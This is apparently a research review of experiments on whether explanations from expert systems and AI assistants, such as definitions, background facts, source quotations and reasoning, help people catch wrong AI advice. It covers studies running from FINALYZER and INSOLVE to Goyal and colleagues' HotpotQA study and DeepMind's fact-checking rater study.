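Southwick divides explanations of a system's reasoning into three categories, and separately mentions an estate-planning system that gave definitions in pop-up menus because its users usually knew little about the subject. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of research on when explanations help, Gregor and Benbasat treat definitions as a fourth category. The table gives an example of each type for a program that diagnoses car faults and has concluded that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine. All the examples except the terminological one are adapted from Southwick.

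| Type | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, or line of reasoning | The data and rules behind the conclusion | You reported that the engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter. |
| Justification, or support | Knowledge of the subject that explains why a rule holds | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails. |
| Control, or strategic | The system's plan for solving the problem | There are three engine subsystems to check, and the symptoms pointed to the fuel system first. |
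| Terminological | The meaning of a term | The carburettor is the part that mixes petrol with air. |

Trace and strategic explanations are model explanations because they describe the system. Terminological explanations are the clearest domain explanations in the table, since the definition of a carburettor stays the same whether the program diagnoses a fault in the carburettor or the battery.

"Justification" is a confusing label because in this literature it means the knowledge behind a rule, not simply an argument for an answer. Many of the experimenters call this knowledge a "deep explanation". The sentence about the clogged filter would be a domain explanation if it appeared in a reference guide to every likely fault, but not if it appeared only because the program had diagnosed a clogged filter.

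### Before or after the conclusion

In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996), Dhaliwal and Benbasat distinguish feedforward explanations, which come before the system's conclusion, from feedback explanations, which follow it.

The terms come from research on how people learn to make judgments from several clues. Suppose a trainee has to look at a company's debts, profits and cash and estimate whether it will fail. The trainee can learn by making an estimate, finding out what happened and adjusting, but this can be slow because a sensible estimate sometimes turns out wrong by bad luck. Alternatively, someone can explain beforehand how each clue relates to failure, so that the trainee has something to apply from the first case.

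Feedforward explanations are attractive for reducing overreliance because they can't be tailored to a conclusion the system hasn't reached, and they give users a chance to form their own view. But users have to guess which parts will matter.

The first large experiment on domain explanations, reported in Dhaliwal's 1993 doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, was not encouraging. In it, 80 novices and experts made financial judgments with the help of an expert system. They used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones. Participants who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments. Using more feedforward explanations had no effect on accuracy, but it went along with higher ratings of how useful the explanations were, which is another reason not to measure an explanation's value with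 a questionnaire.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from feedforward explanations. Participants chose how many explanations to open, so those who opened more may have differed in other ways. The two kinds of explanation differed in content as well as timing, since one gave general knowledge and the other explained a conclusion. Dhaliwal also found that people opened the fewest explanations when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the system. Users who share the system's wrong answer are therefore among the least likely to open an explanation that could correct them.

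### Putting the knowledge one click away

Later researchers adapted Dhaliwal's system and called it FINALYZER. *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) describes how it worked. Participants acted as loan officers and rated a fictional company, Canacom, from 1 to 10 on six questions, such as how easily it could pay its short-term bills and how good its management was. FINALYZER gave analyses and recommendations but no scores. It was a simulation based on the reasoning of six senior financial analysts who had worked through the same case aloud. The analysts had 12 to 23 years of experience.

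FINALYZER offered two sets of explanations. One described how it had reached each recommendation. The other contained deep explanations of financial concepts, which covered each concept's definition, why it matters and how it relates to other concepts. An entry on the current ratio, for example, could define it as short-term assets divided by short-term debts. These entries are domain explanations because they gave general knowledge that didn't depend on the recommendations.

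Systems usually showed users domain knowledge on a separate screen before the analysis. *Enhancing explanations in knowledge-based systems with hypertext* (Mao, Benbasat and Dhaliwal, 1996) proposed linking it to the system's conclusions instead, so that users could click on unfamiliar terms in a recommendation.

Mao and Benbasat published a test of this idea in 2001. The experiment appears to be the one in Mao's 1995 thesis, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, which compared two versions of a financial expert system. Both contained the same information, but only one had hypertext links. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students.

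Links led both novices and experts to open more deep explanations, and participants with links improved their decisions significantly more than those without. Participants with links requested about 37% of their deep explanations while making a judgment. Definitions made up 42% of the deep explanations they requested, compared with 28% in the group without links. People apparently wanted to know what terms meant, but often only when they needed a term to make a decision. Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggested that deep explanations made unfamiliar recommendations easier to understand.

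This fits the theory that effort determines whether people check an answer. The links only made the same knowledge quicker to reach, much as the highlighted path in the maze studies contained the same information as the written directions. In their review, Gregor and Benbasat similarly conclude that people won't use explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommend showing explanations automatically or through links, and fitting them to the case.

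Both groups had access to every kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that domain explanations work better than other kinds. It also doesn't show that participants used the knowledge to test the recommendations. Nah and Benbasat report that the novices in the 2001 study asked for more deep explanations than the experts did, and made decisions closer to those of the analysts behind the system. The definitions may have helped the novices reason about Canacom, or helped them understand and follow the system's recommendations.

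### Stating the principle behind the advice

Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003) came closer to testing domain knowledge itself in *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems*. They gave some participants deep explanations, which stated the domain principles behind the system's recommendations, and gave others no deep explanations. They also showed some participants a hierarchical diagram of how the system's rules fitted together, and showed others the same information without the hierarchy. Combining these two variations produced four groups.

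The researchers mainly measured how well people solved a series of problems and how long they took, and reconstructed each person's strategy from a log of their actions. Performance improved on certain tasks, and people were more likely to adopt the correct strategy when they had support that suited the task.

Measuring problem-solving improves on measuring whether people agree with the system. But Nakatsu and Benbasat attribute the gains to interfaces with "greater explanatory power", which covers the diagram as well as the principles, so their overall conclusion doesn't show how much the principles contributed. Nakatsu's thesis, *Enhancing the explanatory power of intelligent, model-based interfaces*, includes the same experiment and describes the principles as explaining the system's actions, which makes them less independent of the advice than a glossary would be.

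The finding that support has to suit the task is still useful. A principle helps someone understand why something happens, but may not help much when they need to find the one rule that produced a strange result. An experiment that averages results across both tasks could miss a benefit in one of them.

### What novices and experts chose

Most of the early experiments used simulated systems that gave explanations only after a recommendation. A group of accounting researchers wanted to study working systems and practising professionals. Some of them had already built INSOLVE, a system that advised on companies in financial difficulty, and validated it with 17 experts (Collier, Leech and Clark, 1999, *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery*). *Explanation provision and use in an intelligent decision aid* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2004) identifies two obstacles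 to such systems. People could not or did not want to use them, and the systems failed to pass on knowledge to less expert staff. The researchers looked to explanations as a possible remedy.

In their 2006 follow-up experiment, 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 senior or junior staff) worked on a complex judgment with a fully functioning expert system. While entering information, they could open feedforward explanations of how the different pieces of information related to one another. After the recommendation, they could open feedback explanations. The system also included definitions.

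The less experienced staff, whom the researchers treated as novices, used more feedforward explanations than the experts did, as well as more definitions and other factual explanations. The experts used more feedback explanations and more explanations about procedure. This is consistent with people looking for the knowledge they lack. Staff who are still learning how the signs of insolvency relate to one another need that information before they can judge the case, while a partner already knows it and is more interested in how the system reached its conclusion.

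People were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. Among the experts, using feedback explanations, which explain the system's conclusion, led to greater adherence, and the effect grew with the number they used. This was the clearest link between a particular kind of explanation and a change in judgment. The experiment gives good evidence about who wants domain knowledge, but much less about how that knowledge affects their judgment.

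### Agreement is not accuracy

Following a recommendation more often is an improvement only if the recommendation is right. The experiments with FINALYZER have the same problem in a less obvious form. Nah and Benbasat score each group of participants by its distance from the six analysts whose knowledge went into the system:

*D* = |*G*₁ − *S*₁| + |*G*₂ − *S*₂| + … + |*G*₆ − *S*₆|.

*G* is the group's rating on a question, and *S* is the rating the analysts agreed on after two rounds of discussion. A low *D* means close agreement, which Nah and Benbasat call "congruence". In his thesis, Mao calls the outcome "decision accuracy".

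If the analysts rate Canacom's management at 4 and a participant changes a rating from 7 to 5 after using the system, the distance from the analysts' rating falls from 3 to 1, which counts as an improvement. It would count as one even if the management deserved a 7 and the participant had moved from the right answer to a wrong one. The system's analyses always supported the analysts' ratings, so by this measure its advice was never wrong. Such an experiment can show people becoming less reluctant to accept good advice, but it doesn't measure overreliance because it can't show whether they would have caught bad advice.

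Nah and Benbasat compared nine groups of three accounting or business students with six groups of three professionals who regularly made commercial loan decisions. All the groups used FINALYZER with its explanations. The students and professionals started out about equally far from the analysts' ratings. After using the system and discussing the case, the student groups had moved an average of 4.3 points closer, to a distance of 4.9, while the professional groups had moved only 1.7 points closer, to a distance of 6.8.

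By the experiment's measure, students made better loan judgments than professionals. Nah and Benbasat interpret the gap as a difference in how easily the two groups were persuaded, and suggest that the professionals were defending their existing opinions. Some may have been, but at least one had a good reason to disagree. FINALYZER had concluded that Canacom was accepting lower sales relative to its assets in exchange for higher profit margins. The professional replied that one didn't follow from the other, since the margins could have another cause and the low sales could be "just bad management".

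The professionals, who assess loans for a living, also disagreed with one another on the ratings more than the students did, so closeness to six other professionals is a doubtful measure of who is right. The study also had no group without the system, so some of the change in ratings may have come from discussing the case.

### How far the results carry over

The findings about traces apply least well to current systems. MYCIN printed the rules it had actually used, so a doctor could look for mistakes in them. A language model can write a fluent account of its reasons that doesn't describe how it produced the answer. Evidence that experts benefited from reading a system's reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that they would benefit from reading such an account.

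Definitions and principles depend less on the kind of system. A definition of the current ratio is equally true whether the recommendation beside it comes from hand-written rules or a language model. The evidence that people look up terms when they need them and are put off by extra steps is also mainly about people rather than systems. However, the source of the knowledge has changed. FINALYZER's designers based its content on the knowledge of experienced analysts, whereas a present system may generate a definition or principle on request, which may be wrong or chosen to fit its answer.

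The participants also had an unusual advantage, because they were students who had studied accounting but never practised it. Nah and Benbasat call them "educated novices". A definition may be enough to remind such a person how a ratio works. A loan applicant with no training in finance might understand the definition and still not know whether a ratio of 1.2 is good or bad. They would need a fact about the particular case, such as what is normal for companies in the same industry. To test whether that fact helped, an experiment would have to include some wrong advice.

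## Experiments that add domain facts to an AI's advice

Two studies have included wrong AI advice and varied whether people received knowledge of the subject. Goyal and colleagues gave people the missing fact behind a trivia question, and Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns, at the University of Waterloo, gave inexperienced investors expert knowledge about lending. Both studies found that people who had the knowledge accepted wrong advice less often. It is less clear whether their decisions improved overall.

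### Questions with a missing fact

Goyal and colleagues took their questions from HotpotQA, a public collection of trivia questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. A paragraph from one article contains the answer, and a paragraph from the other contains a fact that readers need to recognise it. In the Vikander example, the two articles are about the film and the actress. Every participant saw the question, the paragraph containing the right answer, and the AI's answer. Some also saw the other paragraph, which the researchers call the background.

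One question asks which actor first appeared in the *Blackadder* episode "The Foretelling" and also played Captain Darling in the series. The AI answered Rowan Atkinson. The paragraph about the episode mentions both Atkinson and Tim McInnerny, but not Captain Darling. The background is a short biography of McInnerny that lists Captain Darling among his roles, so readers learn that the AI is wrong and that the correct answer is McInnerny.

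This gives more help than the sentence about Vikander's nationality, but it is still a domain explanation because HotpotQA's creators attached the paragraph to the question, not to an AI's answer.

The answers came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers used a 336-million-parameter version trained to copy answers out of a paragraph. It got about 76% of HotpotQA questions right, with or without the background. The researchers kept only questions that it answered the same way in both cases, with confidence between 55% and 65%. They reasoned that a system could decline to answer below that range and might not need a person to check its answers above it. These filters reduced almost 85,000 candidate questions to 6,212.

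The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States and analysed the responses of 95. They told participants in the instructions that the AI was right 70% of the time. Each person marked whether they agreed with each of ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and how confident they were. Each person received $2.25 for a session of about nine minutes, so they spent less than a minute on each question on average.

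### Fewer wrong answers accepted

People with the background agreed with 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for people without it. Both groups agreed with 88% of the right answers. The cost-benefit account predicts this pattern for a fact that settles the case. If the background had simply made people more cautious, they would have rejected more right answers too.

The size of the effect is uncertain. On average, people accepted 1.8 of the three wrong answers the AI gave them without the background and 1.4 with it. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25 percentage points, and the *p*-value of 0.01 is right at the researchers' threshold for significance.

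The main comparison probably has about 48 people in each group, although the four-group design suggests about 24. *Background Explanations Reduce Users' Over-reliance on AI* (2023), an earlier workshop paper by Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, gives identical figures for two larger groups, which combine people who saw highlighted text with people who didn't. The standard errors also fit groups of about 48. The larger groups make the result a little more reliable, but it still depends on fewer than 300 judgments of wrong answers.

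Some participants knew they were missing something and agreed with the AI anyway. One wrote that some questions were about two games when the article covered only one, but still chose "certain", explaining that "most of the time, AI made the right prediction". Always agreeing is a reasonable strategy when the AI is right 70% of the time, but it means accepting all of the AI's errors.

Participants who were shown the background still accepted almost half of the wrong answers, even though the two short, hand-picked paragraphs on the screen contained everything they needed. They may have skipped the background, or read it without connecting it to the question. The researchers didn't record what participants read, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

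### When the background is irrelevant

A real system would have to find the background itself and would sometimes find irrelevant text, so the researchers gave another group relevant background for about half of the questions and irrelevant background for the rest. For the *Blackadder* question, the irrelevant paragraph was a biography of Rowan Atkinson that didn't mention Captain Darling.

| Background | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
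|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 61% | 73% |
| Relevant (mixed group) | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| Irrelevant (mixed group) | 74% | 60% | 65% |

Irrelevant background did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers, which suggests that relevant background helped because of its content and not because it added text. The evidence for this is weak, however. Within the mixed group, each figure is based on only about 36 judgments, so the difference between 53% and 60% could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52).

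The effect was clearer on right answers. When the background was irrelevant, people rejected about a quarter of them, and their accuracy was 65%, below the 70% they would have scored by agreeing with every answer. They probably expected the background to support a right answer and took the lack of support as a sign that the answer was wrong. For example, the AI correctly named a song from a film starring Jon Voight. The relevant paragraph was about that film, *Midnight Cowboy*, and the irrelevant one was about a different Voight film, which could make the answer look wrong.

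If relevant background gives 78% accuracy, irrelevant background 65% and no background 73%, an automatic system has to find a relevant paragraph at least 62% of the time to be better than showing no background. The samples are too small for this to be more than a rough guide, but the results suggest that poorly chosen facts can be worse than none.

In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy, from 78% without background to 65% with irrelevant background. Their main results instead put accuracy without background at 73%. The researchers probably used the wrong group in the appendix comparison, because its confidence ratings for people without background match those listed elsewhere in the appendix for people with relevant background. The main figures still show a drop of about eight points.

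### Highlighting the important sentences

The cost-benefit account also predicts that people will use a fact more often if it is easier to find. Goyal and colleagues tested this by highlighting, for one group, the sentences in both paragraphs that were needed to answer the question. The highlights made no difference. People given the background accepted 46% of wrong answers with highlights and 47% without them.

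In the workshop paper, Goyal and colleagues report that highlights also had no significant effect on reliance or confidence among people who saw no background. They suggest that highlighting saved little effort because the paragraphs were already short. This is plausible, and it would make the experiment a weak test of whether easier reading helps. In the maze studies, by contrast, the easier format saved people from tracing a long route.

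Later experiments with highlights were no more encouraging, although their highlights explained the AI's answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that highlighting text had no notable effect on overreliance. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a language model's answers to reading and arithmetic questions. Highlights that linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, but they also made students more inclined to accept the answers.

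### Confidence in mistaken judgments

Participants rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 ("very uncertain") to 5 ("very certain"). With the background, average confidence in correct judgments rose from 4.05 to 4.49. Confidence in mistaken judgments rose too, from 3.55 to 3.89, which is close to "certain". People who feel sure of a mistaken judgment are less likely to look further or ask someone else.

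The evidence for the rise in mistaken confidence is suggestive. Its *p*-value is 0.03, which misses the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they were testing many differences, though their summary calls the rise significant. The evidence for the rise in confidence in correct judgments is much stronger. The main paper reports a *p*-value of 0.08, but this can't be right, since the difference is about six times its standard error. The workshop paper marks it as significant.

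The rise also doesn't prove that the background made anyone surer of the same mistake. Suppose ten people wrongly accept Vikander, five hesitantly and five with confidence. If the background leads the five hesitant people to change their minds, average confidence among those who are still wrong goes up, even though nobody became more confident. The experiment compared people who received the background with different people who didn't, so it can't rule this out.

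Some judgments scored as confident mistakes may have been correct. The question about the Jon Voight film calls it "a 1965 film", but according to the background, *Midnight Cowboy* is a 1969 film based on a 1965 novel. HotpotQA still lists the AI's answer as correct. A reader who rejected the answer because of the wrong date would have lowered the group's accuracy and, if confident, raised its confidence in mistaken judgments. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably contains human errors.

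People with the background were more confident overall, but confidence also became a somewhat better guide to who was right. The gap between people's confidence in correct and mistaken judgments grew from 0.42 to 0.70 standard deviations.

An explanation of the AI can affect confidence differently. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and handed over predictions more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when they saw that the AI's logic differed from their own. A fact about Vikander gives users no such logic to compare with their own, so it may help them judge the answer without helping them judge their own ability.

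### Why accuracy barely changed

Although people caught many more errors with the background, their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The reason is that most of the AI's answers were right, and the background didn't change how people treated those. Accuracy without the background was

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.39 ≈ 0.73,

and with it,

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.53 ≈ 0.77.

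The left-hand term, for right answers, is the same in both lines. In the other term, the share of wrong answers that people rejected rose by 14 percentage points, but only three in ten answers were wrong, so accuracy rose by 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 points. An experiment would need about 1,800 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain from 73% to 77%, and this one had fewer than 500 in each.

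The gain shrinks further as the AI becomes more accurate. The next table is based on the assumption that people still accept 88% of right answers, and 61% or 47% of wrong ones, however accurate the AI is.

| AI's accuracy | User without background | User with background | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 78.2% | 81.0% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 83.1% | 84.5% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 0.7 |

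With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the background raises the user's accuracy by less than one point, and the user does almost nine points worse than the AI alone. Out of 1,000 answers, the user with the background catches about 27 of the 50 errors but rejects 114 of the 950 right answers. Underreliance is the larger problem at this level of AI accuracy, and the background did not reduce it.

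The user beats the AI only when the errors they catch outnumber the right answers they reject. If *U* is underreliance and *O* is overreliance, this happens when the AI's accuracy is below

(1 − *O*) ÷ (1 − *O* + *U*).

That limit is about 76% without the background and 82% with it, so the background slightly widens the range of systems that a person can usefully check.

In practice, people who know that an AI is right 95% of the time would probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. To be as accurate as the AI alone while still catching 53% of its errors, they could reject no more than 2.8% of its right answers, compared with 12% in the experiment. After rejecting a wrong answer, users would also have to find the right one themselves. The experiment didn't require this, so the figures in the table are optimistic in that respect.

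The background still helps people catch more errors at every level of accuracy in the table, without leading them to reject more right answers. With the 95% AI, they catch about seven more errors in every 1,000 answers. That hardly matters for trivia, but it would if the errors were dangerous drug interactions. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in stakes because it counts rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad.

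### Expert knowledge in a lending simulator

Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, studied a decision that depends on several uncertain considerations, unlike a trivia question that one missing fact can settle. Participants who were not experts invested money in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to strangers through a website and lose money if the borrower doesn't repay. An AI assistant helped them choose.

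The researchers obtained their domain knowledge from expert decision makers. An experienced lender might know, for example, that borrowers who already spend much of their income on debt have little left if something goes wrong. Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the wider project, which began with work domain analysis. Engineers use this method to map a job's purpose, the principles and limits that govern it, and the resources it involves. Dikmen used it to find where domain knowledge could improve the usual explanations of AI, and later designed decision aids based on that knowledge.

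Dikmen and Burns compared people who had access to the domain knowledge with people who didn't. Those who had it relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and reported less trust in it. Their overall investing performance was no better.

The effect on reliance is encouraging because lending is much closer to the decisions that AI supports at work. It suggests that knowledge can help people resist wrong advice even when it doesn't determine the right decision. But trust was also lower, so the knowledge may instead have made people warier of the assistant in general. If so, they may have rejected some good advice along with the bad, which would also help explain why their performance didn't improve.

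Performance could also have stayed the same because an investor who rejects a bad loan still has to put the money somewhere, and may choose another loan that is just as bad.

Another lending study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found a similar gap between reliance and results when an AI gave the outcome it predicted along with its recommendation. People who saw the predicted outcomes tended to be worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but performance was similar across all groups. The study was a small pilot, and most of its effects were not statistically significant.

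### One lending experiment or two?

In an experiment in Dikmen's thesis, 60 people made investment decisions with an AI assistant. One group saw domain knowledge on a separate display, another saw it inside the assistant, and a third didn't have it. As in the article, people with access to the knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but in the thesis they also performed better at the task.

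The two reports may describe the same experiment. They share an author, a year, an investing task with an AI assistant, and the finding on wrong advice. The article compares people with and without domain knowledge, which would fit the thesis if the researchers had combined the thesis's two groups that received domain knowledge. But Dikmen doesn't state in either abstract that the participants are the same, and the results differ on trust as well as performance. The article reports less trust in the assistant, while the thesis reports only a limited effect on how people perceived the AI.

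If the data are the same, the difference in performance must come from the analysis. The article refers to "overall investing performance" and the thesis to "task performance", so they may have measured different things. For example, if an investor turned down a risky loan that the AI recommended and chose a safer one that happened to default, a measure of decision quality would count this as a success, but a measure of returns would count it as a failure. Comparing three groups instead of two could also change the result.

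If the data are different, two experiments have conflicting results on performance. Since it isn't settled whether the data are different, it is safest to count the lower reliance on wrong advice as a single finding and to treat the effect on performance as unknown.

A separate display of the knowledge stays the same whatever the assistant recommends, and investors can consult it before they look at the advice. Knowledge shown inside the assistant is easier to reach when making a decision, which helped users of the hypertext system in the 1990s, but people may take it as support for the recommendation. Dikmen's summary of the results combines the groups that used each display, so it doesn't indicate which display worked better.

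Dikmen also interviewed participants in the 60-person study. They had different ideas of how the AI worked and used it at different points in their decisions. An investor who chooses loans before consulting the AI could use domain knowledge to make the initial choice, while one who starts from the AI's recommendations would need that knowledge to decide which to reject. Dikmen concluded that designing for non-experts is complicated, and used the interviews and experimental results to diagram how people moved from information to a decision.

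In an earlier part of the thesis, an online study with 100 participants found that adding domain knowledge to explanations of credit approvals improved perceptions of the AI in some respects, depending on the context. In Goyal and colleagues' study, however, participants rated their satisfaction slightly lower when given the background (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.13 without it), although the difference wasn't significant.

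### Older systems and no replications

Both lines of research are old for AI research. Dikmen submitted the thesis in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, and Goyal and colleagues used BERT when it was already dated. Current language models answer questions like these far more accurately, which moves them towards the bottom of the accuracy table, where background facts add little to the total. They also write long answers, and Goyal and colleagues did not expect their findings to apply directly to those.

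BERT's users saw a name and a paragraph, but a chatbot usually gives reasons as well, so any background information appears alongside the AI's own explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging whether its answers were reliable. One person asked whether Tesla launched its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox, which requires two facts, as HotpotQA questions do. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, spent three more rounds checking the individual facts and reached the right answer. A chatbot's explanation can therefore contain facts that expose its errors, but this user was alerted by a contradiction, which a consistent wrong answer would not have contained.

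Nobody appears to have published a replication of the background experiment or the lending experiment in 2025 or 2026, perhaps partly because researchers have concentrated on other kinds of explanation. According to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI*, most studies of tasks such as predicting loan repayment have tested explanations based on input features, with inconclusive results. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether explanations help consumers spot errors in credit decisions, but it studied how to explain the AI's role rather than how to teach people about credit.

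The closest recent experiments give users evidence from sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* compares retrieved passages with explanations written by a language model, and *Show me the evidence* examines evidence and explanations in fact-checking. Neither isolates the effect of supplying a missing domain fact, but both use help that current systems can produce for any question, without anyone preparing the facts beforehand.

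## Experiments that compare source evidence with the AI's argument

Language models usually present the quotations and search results they find together with a verdict and an argument for it. Several groups of researchers have tested what difference it makes to show users only the source evidence.

Fact-checking suits this comparison because the AI's output comes in separate parts. When a system checks a claim about vitamin C in strawberries, it produces search results, quotations from web pages, an argument based on the quotations, and a verdict. Researchers can show one group the whole output and another group only the quotations, keeping the claim and the AI's research the same. They couldn't do this with a model that takes a scan and outputs only "tumour likely", because it produces no evidence or argument for a person to read. Most factual claims also have a settled answer, so researchers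 can score people's judgments.

### Google DeepMind's rater study

AI companies pay people to rate their models' output, and use the ratings to train and evaluate new models. Rating becomes harder as the models improve. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what kind of AI help makes raters more accurate. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical item, an answer about why some lakes are green mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater judges whether the next sentence, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," is accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The raters were online workers with no special skill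 in fact-checking. All of them, including those without AI help, could search the web.

The AI assistant was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, and copied the most relevant passages word for word. It then used them to argue for a verdict on each claim and gave an overall verdict. In the strawberry example, it quoted health advice that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and a food database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. A reader can compare these two numbers without the assistant's argument.

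The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict among the remaining outputs as its answer, and the share of those outputs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided participant, so having people decide every case would have lowered accuracy. But its confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided participants was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore concentrated on these sentences, where people could improve on the assistant's accuracy. This is a demanding test, because the assistant is less accurate on these sentences than the people it is helping.

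### Ten versions of the same help

The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. Another saw the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of the reasoning (always with the quotations it cited), the verdicts and the confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" between two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

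The table shows how often participants judged the 280 sentences correctly in some of these groups.

| What participants saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |
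| Debate | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Quotations probably raised accuracy by six percentage points. The paper's appendix gives the unaided accuracy as 67.3% three times, and the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply about 67.4%. A chart caption gives it as 69.3%, which would make the gain four points.

Quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when it was right, but on the sentences it got wrong, accuracy fell to about 45%, compared with 61.5% for people who had no help. Jain and colleagues call this drop below unaided performance overreliance. They couldn't measure it by counting accepted verdicts, because people who saw only quotations had no verdict to accept.

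The harm from reasoning with verdicts is well supported (*p* < 0.001). The benefit of quotations is less certain, because its *p*-value of 0.023 comes from one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and with that many comparisons at least one can easily look significant by chance. Quotations did significantly better overall than the debate, and better than a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other forms of help. The finding that quotations did no harm is based on about 110 sentences, so a small harm could have gone unnoticed.

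Search results alone didn't improve accuracy, although people spent longer on them than on any other form of help. Accuracy seems to have improved because the assistant selected a few relevant quotations from those results. Every form of help made people slower than having none, so in terms of the cost-benefit account, the quotations probably helped by making a check more likely to expose an error rather than by saving effort.

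Offering people more money made little difference. In additional groups, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the assistant got wrong, this raised the accuracy of people working without help from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse. In the maze studies, a larger reward did reduce overreliance, possibly because effort is enough to spot a path that goes through a wall but may not be enough to find the flaw in a fluent argument.

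### How people and the AI together reached 91.3%

To get the best combined result, the researchers divided the work. They accepted the assistant's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, about 92.4% of which it got right. For the other 280, they collected several ratings per sentence from people who saw the search results and quotations, and took the majority vote, which was right 84.5% of the time. Combined accuracy was therefore

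0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 84.5% ≈ 91%,

where 0.854 and 0.146 are the shares of sentences in the two groups. The paper's exact figure is 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

Raters never saw most of the sentences in this total. The same division of work with unaided raters gave 89.3%, so the quotations appear to have added two points. The researchers acknowledge that part of this gain may be due to practice, because the final round was open to people who had taken part before. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new sentences.

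### Why the benefit disappeared

The researchers later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than the raters had achieved with quotations when they were less practised. Search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference to accuracy. The full output, including verdicts and confidence, reduced it to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004).

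Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. The assistant's quotations gave raters better evidence than their own web searches did, but that advantage shrank as they improved. The verdicts still misled them, so skill at the task was not enough to prevent overreliance.

Practised raters without any help reached 90.3% when combined with the assistant in the same way, compared with the earlier 91.3% with quotations. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later round collected fewer ratings per sentence, but they suggest that practice could account for about half of the two points that the quotations seemed to add.

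### Wikipedia passages against ChatGPT's explanations

An older study found a similar pattern with weaker AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether 20 claims each were true or false. Half the claims were true. They came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for each claim, and another saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. ChatGPT was given the same paragraphs and was right 78% of the time.

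| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

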